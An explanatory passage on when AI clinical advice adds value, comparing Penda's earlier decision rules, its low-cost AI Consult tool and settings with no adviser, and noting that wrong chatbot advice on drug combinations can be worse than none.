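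For an organisation, the alternative to AI may be simpler software. Before Penda used language models, it had fixed decision rules for some common conditions. Together with other efforts to improve quality, the rules raised the share of care that followed national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. Penda moved to AI because the rules could not cover the variety of patients clinicians saw. A clinic without such rules might get much of the benefit of AI by adopting them, and a study that compares AI only with no help would overstate what AI adds.

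Many people have no good alternative to AI. Agweyu and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. AI Consult cost about four cents per patient. At that price, even a small reduction in errors could be worthwhile where the clinician has no senior colleague to ask, although the trial could not show that patients recovered more often.

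People with no adviser also have less to lose from an imperfect one, and even the very unreliable AI in Shaw and Nave's experiments helped people on average. On some questions, though, wrong advice is worse than none. Someone with no access to a pharmacist can often choose not to combine two drugs, but might combine them if a chatbot wrongly says it is safe.
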